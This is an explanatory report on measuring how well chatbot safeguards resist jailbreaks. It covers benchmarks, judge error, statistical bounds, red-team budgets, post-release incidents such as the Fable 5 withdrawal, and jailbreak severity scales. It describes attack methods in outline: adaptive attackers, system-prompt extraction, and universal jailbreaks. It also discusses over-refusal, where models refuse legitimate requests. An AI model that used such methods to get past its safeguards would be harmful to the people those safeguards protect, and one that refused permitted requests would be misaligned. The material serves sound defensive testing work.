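OWASP's AI Testing Guide organises tests in a similar way. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and lists its four layers as application, model, data and infrastructure. In OWASP's repository, threat modelling comes before the tests, and each test has a number. Prompt injection is AITG-APP-01, the first of the application tests, and indirect prompt injection is AITG-APP-02. An adaptation of the guide on skills.cat gives each test an objective, an approach, observable indicators and remediation. Case C fits these fields easily:

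| Field | Entry for case C |
|---|---|
| Objective | Determine whether a visitor who has not logged in can get an abusive reply |
| Test approach | Send 300 different requests to a copy of the live chatbot |
| Observable indicators | A reply that insults a person or group in the shop's own voice |
| Remediation | Adjust the output filter, restrict the topics or use staff-written replies |

The team should not rely on a test's title to tell what it covers. In the adaptation, "Testing for Unsafe Outputs" checks for text that could attack other software, such as a database command. A chatbot could pass that test and still insult customers.

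### FORTRESS and its benign counterparts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built to test safeguards against serious misuse. Its public set has 500 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence and crime. Experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, tried tactics on several leading models and then wrote the requests. A second expert reviewed each one. The red-teamers divided their attention fairly evenly among developers, because a request refined against one company's model may work unusually well on that company's other models.

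Experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request, to check whether a reply gives an attacker something useful beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. A panel of language models answers these questions. Some early benchmarks searched replies for words such as "sorry", which fails when a model apologises and then does what the user asked.

The kettle shop could write similar questions for case C. Does the reply insult an identifiable person or group? Are the insulting words the chatbot's own, or is it quoting a customer's complaint? Would the reply still look abusive in a screenshot without the rest of the conversation?

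Each FORTRESS request has a benign counterpart on the same subject to test for over-refusal. In one pair, about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, the benign request is only for an account of what happened. Refusing it would be over-refusal, because it is a legitimate history question.

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models and gave each one a risk score and an over-refusal score out of 100. Lower is better for both. Developers have since released much newer models, but these results show why a test needs both scores:

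| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of the four models. OpenAI's o1 scores 7.6 points higher on risk but only about a quarter as high on over-refusal, and many companies would prefer o1's balance.

For case C, testers could pair a request to insult a delivery driver with a message from a customer who quotes a driver's insult and wants to complain. If the chatbot refuses nine of 300 such messages, its over-refusal rate is 3%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. The rate for ordinary messages should be lower, because the testers chose the 300 to resemble abuse. The shop should also test a sample of everyday questions about kettles, since those make up most of its traffic.

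### Plain requests and the MLCommons benchmark

A blunt demand for an insult is easy to recognise, so a test suite full of them will make a chatbot look safer than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by sending the same requests with and without jailbreaks.

They chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent them to eight models whose weights anyone can download. They then applied known jailbreaks to the requests and sent them again. The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap:

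resilience gap = safe replies to plain requests (%) − safe replies under attack (%)

Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely by hazard:

| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain requests | Unsafe replies, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

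Violent crime looks nearly solved only when requests are plain. Under attack, its rate is close to those of the other hazards, which all fall between about 15% and 23%. The 1.56% is also a rough figure, because it comes from three unsafe replies out of only 192 (24 requests to each of eight models). Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found a much wider gap across 31 models, which failed on 3.84% of plainly worded requests but about 55% of reworded ones.

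Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may have resisted the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread their replies. A model might also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if it is harmless. Testers could check for this by sending harmless requests in the same disguises.

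In the benchmark's 2025 draft, Goel and colleagues tested 39 models and found that safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a much larger overall gap than in 2026. The smaller gap in 2026 does not show that models improved, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in the 2026 test still had an average gap of about 21 points.

These results could help the kettle shop choose a model, but they cannot show whether its finished chatbot meets the 1% limit. The benchmark did not test longer conversations, tools, or the shop's own instructions and filter. Most of its grades compare a model with a reference model, so a model graded "Good" is about as safe as the reference, whatever the reference's own rate is.

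### Judges that disagree

The attack success rate also depends on the judge. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 921 items with known answers. One judge missed 84.8% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the safe ones. Another missed only 11.4% but wrongly flagged 75.9%.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are really abusive. If the error rates stayed the same, the lenient judge would report an attack success rate of

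0.10 × 0.152 + 0.90 × 0.013 ≈ 2.7%

and the strict judge, reading the same replies, would report

0.10 × 0.886 + 0.90 × 0.759 ≈ 77%

The judge in version 1.0 is a group of language models. On 859 replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, because even a perfectly safe model would then have 37.9% of its replies flagged, and the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark's replies than on the labelled ones, perhaps because more of them are obvious refusals. The shop should check any judge on replies from its own chatbot and not rely on a published error rate.

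Human reviewers also disagree. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of the 859 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. One person labelled the remaining replies, so the labels used to check the judge depend heavily on that person's opinions.

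Some judges also do worse on particular kinds of attack. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that MLCommons withheld results from an intermediate version because it did not know how reliable its judge was for each family of attacks. MLCommons (2026) warns that a judge's average score can hide these weaknesses. Version 1.0 left out the results for one of its twelve attacks because of a limitation in the judge.

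For case C, the shop can tolerate false alarms better than misses because staff can read the flagged replies. At a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the judge would flag about 114 of 300 harmless replies, which one person could read in an afternoon. Misses are harder to find because nobody reads the replies the judge passes. The testers can estimate the miss rate by adding replies they know to be abusive and counting how many the judge passes.

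### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and get no abusive replies. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At *p* = 1%, the probability of seeing no successes is about 4.9%. Higher success rates make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. For *n* attempts with no successes, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

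The chatbot just meets the shop's limit, assuming a perfect judge. If the judge misses 16.4% of abusive replies, the bound rises to about 1.2%, and the testers need about 360 clean verdicts instead of 300 to meet the limit. One real success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6% even with a perfect judge.

A 1% limit also gives less protection than it seems to. If every attempt has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

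1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Goel and colleagues point out that an attacker has to succeed only once. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 5%, the shop would need an attack success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Demonstrating that rate would take nearly 6,000 trials without a successful attack. Automated testing makes this feasible, but the judge also has to assess every reply, and a person has to check the ones it flags.

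The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 requests and send each one ten times, they get 300 replies, but a request that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case where all ten attempts give the same result, the test has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is about 9.5%. The shop would learn more from 300 different requests, although it still needs some repeats to find requests that succeed only occasionally.

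Small tests give much wider ranges. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a language model to attack three leading models in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, a rate of 26.7%. If the conversations count as independent trials, the 95% range is roughly 8% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed in one each. Two failures in five give a range of about 5% to 85%, so the experiment is too small to rank the models.

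The attacking model also refused to write an attack three times, all in conversations with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that this may have made Gemini look more resistant. The shop should count only attempts that reach its chatbot.

### Rerunning the suite after a change

When the shop changes its model or instructions, it reruns the suite to look for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). NVISO notes that a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero make these runs easier to reproduce. With less random variation, a changed reply is more likely to come from the update. The shop still needs a run at the live temperature to estimate the attack success rate.

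Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests publishing the attack success rate for each family of attack strategies with every model release, and blocking deployments that do worse on the leading attack procedures and types of content. Separate rates can reveal a new weakness that an overall average hides, but each is based on fewer attempts. If the shop spreads 300 attempts evenly over ten families, each family gets 30, and one with no successes still has an upper bound of about 9.5% on its attack success rate.

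Detecting a small regression takes many attempts. The shop would need nearly 800 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the attack success rate has risen from 1% to 3%.

Repeating a failed test until it passes is also a mistake. If attacks on a chatbot succeed 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that all 300 attempts in a test will fail. If the team runs the suite ten times without changing anything, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The team should therefore record every run and try again for a pass only after a real fix.

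A suite also becomes less informative as developers use it to fix the chatbot. If they adjust the filter until it catches all 300 requests, the next perfect score shows mainly that the filter recognises those requests. FORTRESS has a private set, and MLCommons does not publish its attack prompts, partly so that developers cannot train their models on them. The shop can likewise withhold some requests from its developers and replace them once the developers have used them to fix the chatbot.

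### Attackers who learn from refusals

NVISO describes a chatbot that was never supposed to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested this rule with a suite that included known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the suite did not contain.

Attackers can also use the chatbot's replies to choose their next attempt. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's conversations, GPT-5.2 firmly refused the first request. The attacking model then changed the stated purpose, and the second request succeeded. These two attempts were not independent, because the attacker wrote the second in response to the first refusal. The other three jailbreaks succeeded in the first round, so the experiment does not show that persistence usually matters more than a good opening.

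The earlier calculation used the same 1% chance for all 100 attempts. For an attacker who learns, let *h*ₖ be the chance that attempt *k* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

If a visitor starts with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and after 20 refusals has learned enough to raise it to 5%, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99% instead of 63%. Visitors can also learn from each other. Once somebody posts a working message online, the next person's first attempt may be almost certain to succeed.

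Learning does not always help the attacker. In Owiredu-Ashley's conversations without a jailbreak, the models tended to settle into firm refusals in the later rounds, so an attacker who keeps trying in the same conversation might do worse than one who starts over.

A fixed suite cannot measure these changing chances, because its fiftieth request is the same whatever the chatbot replied to the forty-ninth. The shop needs testers who read each refusal before deciding what to try next. Their results depend on their skill and how long they keep trying, so the shop has to record both alongside the attack success rate.

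## Testing against attackers with a stated budget

McDermott and Fox proposed that developers form a test team with the same skills and resources as the actor in the abuse case, and let it attack the system. For case C, the kettle shop could ask people with no technical background to spend an evening trying to get the chatbot to produce an insult.

Stronger actors are harder to imitate. A team standing in for the Nazgul needs 90 days and an organisation's budget, which is a large expense for a shop testing a chatbot about kettles. Weak actors are also hard to imitate, because specialists cannot forget what they know. If specialists playing a novice fail, the shop has evidence about a stronger attacker than the one it meant to test. If they succeed, it still doesn't know whether a novice would have.

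This kind of testing is usually called red teaming. Testers often report a success rate for a fixed number of attempts, but they increasingly also report the hours, attempts, dollars or computation an attack required.

### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute had experts look for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack.

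That fortyfold improvement applies to only one kind of request. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An attack time is therefore close to meaningless without the kind of request it applies to. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

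In April 2026 the Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's system card, experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The Institute could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

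*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the US think tank CNAS, cites a similar result from Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5. The Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

The results of seven hours in one year and six in the next came from tests on different subjects, and the testers had improved in between, so they don't show that safeguards had stopped improving. Davies says the team finds more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. By the end of 2025 it had been doing this for two years, so each hour of testing draws on a lot of earlier work that isn't counted. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, but doesn't say how much longer.

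### Anthropic's 198,000 attempts

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports testers' effort in attempts as well as hours. The classifiers tested were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers in a bounty programme looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight set questions. Language models scored the answers against a list of details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

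A universal jailbreak had to reach that mark on all eight questions. The researchers called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it did so on more than five. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues had tested three other designs in much the same way:

| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them |
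|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but it also had the fewest attempts. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.14 universal jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding none would be

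e^(−1.14) ≈ 32%

The old safeguards would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting the same headline result. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly stronger evidence, because the old rate would have produced 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also have separate evidence for the new design. In about 7,000 recorded exchanges, combining two kinds of classifier stopped more attacks than using either kind alone. The final system is probably better, but the failed search is weaker evidence of this than its size suggests.

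The 1,736 hours are also a total for all participants. If 100 people had shared them equally, each would have spent about 17 hours, less time than it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability. One person working for months is a different kind of attacker from 100 people who each try for two days.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the third design in the table without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme later found some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

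### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has tried to estimate what jailbreaks cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models in June and July on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They ran 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a library of known techniques, and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same library.

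Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72 requests for the subject. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

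| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The first two prices are FAR.AI's spending on the model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They cover the use of the model. An attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would also have to build one, and the prices don't include that labour.

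The prices also depend on how they are calculated. For cyber requests alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 at $24. In an appendix to the technical report, Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and screens candidates cheaply first. An attacker who gives every candidate the full test would pay $954. The models rank in the same order under either method, so the figures are useful for comparing models, though they are poor estimates of absolute prices.

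The announcement also overstates the $58 result. It describes an attack that worked in every subject tested, but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in any one of the five subjects, and reports finding none for biology on Grok 4.5.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because a search that finds nothing has no cost per success. By the 3/*n* rule, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, as many as about one in 333 could still work, and the bound is the cost of searching at that rate. Grok 4.5 gets the same bound for biology, even though it was the cheapest model to break elsewhere. The real cost for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might be far higher, or it may be impossible to break them with this library.

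It might also be lower for somebody with a better method. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had the same library but knew which parts tend to work.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. In its automated tests of 7,826 harmful aims, most of the attacks that worked were adaptive, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed.

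Test results for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of attacker matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any subject, with random or expert attacks. The AI Security Institute had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference, and the tests used different requests. Even so, a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's result would have underestimated what a skilled team could do.

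### Risk against computation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures effort in computing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about a month on a thousand Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That total shows that OpenAI looked hard, but an inefficient search can use any amount of computing time, so the total should be reported with a description of the search and its results.

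Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed a way to report computation and success together. They point out that an attack success rate after ten queries ignores how much computation each query takes, although one kind of attack may need many times more per query than another. A model also gets the same score whether the attack succeeds on the first query or the tenth.

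Their risk-compute curve avoids both problems. For each number of queries *k*, the testers calculate

*R*(*k*) = share of attacks that have succeeded within *k* queries

*C*(*k*) = average computation per attack up to that point

and plot *R* against *C*. A curve that rises steeply belongs to a model that is cheap to break. To sum it up in one number, Ehghaghi and colleagues take the computation at which *R* first reaches 50%, and call it infinite if *R* never gets there within the limit on queries.

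They count computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a model. Running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* of them. An attack needs more operations if it also runs a second model, or works backwards through the target to see which changes would help. The table gives some of their results, in trillions of operations needed to reach 50%. The gradient attack works backwards, so it requires a copy of the model.

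| Model | Ready-made templates | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | Not reached |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | 24.5 | 189.0 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model cost 20 times as much to break as the smaller one with the gradient attack, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker would choose the templates, so the gradient attack result overstates the larger model's protection. The extra safety training made templates slightly more expensive and the gradient attack much cheaper. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language. The cost of breaking the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so the average could be well above the cost for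 the easiest kind.

These were small models that anyone can download, and the three attacks did not adapt to particular defences. The absolute numbers are also uncertain because they may leave out the model that judges each reply, which Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula includes. By that formula, a single verdict should take about 32 trillion operations, more than the 8.2 trillion in the table for a whole attack on the smallest model.

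Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their measure with the work factor in classical security, which is the computation an attacker needs to break a system. The comparison is limited because nobody knows the best attack on a language model. A risk-compute curve shows how much computation one known attack needs, and somebody may find another that needs less. With a well-designed cipher, decades of analysis suggest that nobody can do much better than trying every key, so key length gives a fair estimate of the computation an attacker needs.

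For the kettle shop, the curve is most useful as a way to state a limit. If *B* is the actor's budget and *r* the highest acceptable risk, the shop could require

*R*ₐ(*B*) ≤ *r* for every attack *a* on an agreed list

where *R*ₐ(*B*) is the risk on attack *a*'s curve at a cost of *B*. If the shop rents a model whose size the supplier keeps secret, it cannot calculate operations, and will have to use dollars.

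### A budget for case C

Besides the visitor in case C, the team could add an actor with more resources, such as an agency that somebody has paid to embarrass the shop, and give each a budget:

| | Visitor | Paid agency |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | No technical training | Two experienced red-teamers |
| Time | Four hours | Ten working days each |
| Money | None | $1,000 for computing |
| Access | The public chat, with its usual message limits | The same, plus a copy of the model if anyone can download it |
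| Information | Anything on the open web | The same, plus the developer instructions |
| Test | 60 people, working separately | One team |

All these figures are assumptions. In OWASP's form, the first column becomes "Verify that 60 people without technical training, each with four hours, the public chat and anything they can find on the web, get no abusive reply." The requirement must also specify the shop's definition of abuse, the configuration under test and a limit on over-refusal.

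Unlike a fixed suite, which counts attempts, this test counts people, so the shop can estimate what share of similar visitors would succeed. If all 60 testers fail, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 4.9%. If 1,000 such visitors try in a year, as many as 49 might still get their screenshot. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 testers and 1,200 hours.

It is also a much harder test than the earlier limit of 1% per attempt. A chatbot that only just met that limit would give an abusive reply to most visitors who made 100 attempts, and a visitor could easily make that many in four hours. The shop's owner might reasonably decide that allowing no abusive replies is too strict for this case and accept that, say, one visitor in ten will get one.

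A tester who has a free evening but is paid a flat fee may stop after 20 minutes, so the shop should pay a bonus for each success and record the time each person spent. The paid team should also decide in advance which attacks to try first, because a team that starts with its weakest attacks could run out of money before trying the stronger ones and report a pass. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this scheduling problem for testers with a fixed library of known attacks.

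### Failed searches and stronger attackers

If the visitors succeed, the shop can assume the agency would too, because the agency has everything they had and more, but the shop learns almost nothing about the agency if they fail.

Even after a very long search finds nothing, a well-funded attacker can still have a good chance of success. Suppose Anthropic's testers had the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour they worked. Finding none in 1,736 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours, though the true rate may be much lower. Three people working eight hours a day for the Nazgul's 90 days would have 2,160 hours, which at one every 580 hours gives them a 98% chance of finding at least one.

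The calculation also assumes that the three attackers are only as skilled as the average bounty hunter. A real team of this kind would probably learn from its failures, build tools and pick its members carefully, which would raise its rate over time. More hours of the same testing would not show how large the increase would be. The shop would have to hire people with those skills, or find a design in which the attackers' skill makes no difference, as it did for refunds.

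Budgets also go out of date as attacks get easier. CNAS describes a method that made jailbreaks easier to find, published in February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported its result. An hour of testing done before February therefore gives a company less evidence about attackers who have the method. The shop should set an expiry date for each budgeted test and repeat the test early if an attack that takes less effort appears, giving testers the new attack from the start.

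## Rating jailbreaks found after release

Even thorough testing can miss a jailbreak that somebody finds after the product is released. The company then has to decide how serious it is, often quickly and on incomplete evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one such finding, and Anthropic's most powerful public model went offline for nearly three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

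Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the government barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

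CNAS reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the US had never before used such controls to restrict an AI model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

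During the dispute, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions could be true, but neither shows how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic later tried to measure that and found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something worse in response to other requests. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but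 it was judging its own product while that product was off the market.

Anthropic classifies the finding as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets no further than the company's safety margin. It rates narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, as more serious, and universal jailbreaks as the most serious. In June, people outside the company had no agreed way to check such a classification.

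### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that give help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer gives marks on four axes:

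| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
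| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | The technique is already public |

Write *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* for the four scores and *f* for the conversion from their sum to a level. The final rating *L* then follows two rules:

*L* = 0 if *g* = 0

*L* ≥ *f*(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*) if *g* > 0

The sum is the minimum rating, which raters may increase using their judgement. Anthropic gives three example reasons to do so: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

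The floor stops a developer from working out an embarrassing rating and then arguing for a lower one. It doesn't constrain the scores that go into the sum, and a developer who wanted a lower rating would do best to argue that the capability gain is zero, because that ends the scoring. If the gain scores above zero, a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly can still get a high total from the other axes if it is broad, easy and public.

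Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak might need an expert prompter but produce work that impresses professional hackers. If a jailbreak produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert could pick out the two real ones, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

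A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher reports it in confidence, but that score can rise to the maximum overnight if somebody posts the jailbreak online. It would be sensible to record the total score for both cases from the start, so that the company knows how much a leak would matter.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high. If somebody got a model to do the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring would stop there, and the finding would be rated CJS-0.

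The 2021 version also shows why Anthropic lets judgement raise a rating. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth. But an unknown critical flaw in very widely used software is the sort of output that Anthropic says could justify a higher rating by itself.

A technique can provide capability gain even when a tool for the harmful task already exists. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that the task needs. The score therefore doesn't automatically fall to zero if only specialists can operate the existing tool.

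The baseline has changed since July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese model that anyone can download and that can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but if their findings are right, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave attackers only what GLM-5.3 already offers would now get a lower rating than in June. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But the rating would fall because attackers have better tools, so a lower rating doesn't mean they have become less dangerous.

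The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies' models both find a certain kind of flaw, but only after a jailbreak. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can score their own jailbreak at zero, and neither has a reason to fix it. The draft compares a jailbreak with tools and information that attackers already have, but it is unclear whether these include a model that attackers must jailbreak first. A final version should make this clear.

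### Rival scales

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but were meant for government officials, who may have to deal with jailbreaks of any company's model on any dangerous subject.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, across one subject or across several | Breadth, though CJS covers only cyber misuse |
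| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation |

Depth is the most useful addition, because a jailbreak that wears off after one reply may give an attacker only a paragraph of advice, while one that lasts through hours of an agent's work may let the agent carry out much of the attack. CJS could reflect this difference only indirectly, as greater capability gain or less effort. But CNAS doesn't explain how to combine its four axes into a rating, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether to take a model offline.

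CNAS cares more about who does the rating. It wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other companies' models. Depending on the assessment, the response could be a patch, a broader correction to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, for the worst cases, an end to public access. In June the Commerce Department went almost directly to ending public access.

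The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores techniques instead of incidents. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*)

*BV* and *BM* are the shares of vendors and models that the technique affects, *RT* is the share of test subjects to which it can be adapted, and *FD* is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%.

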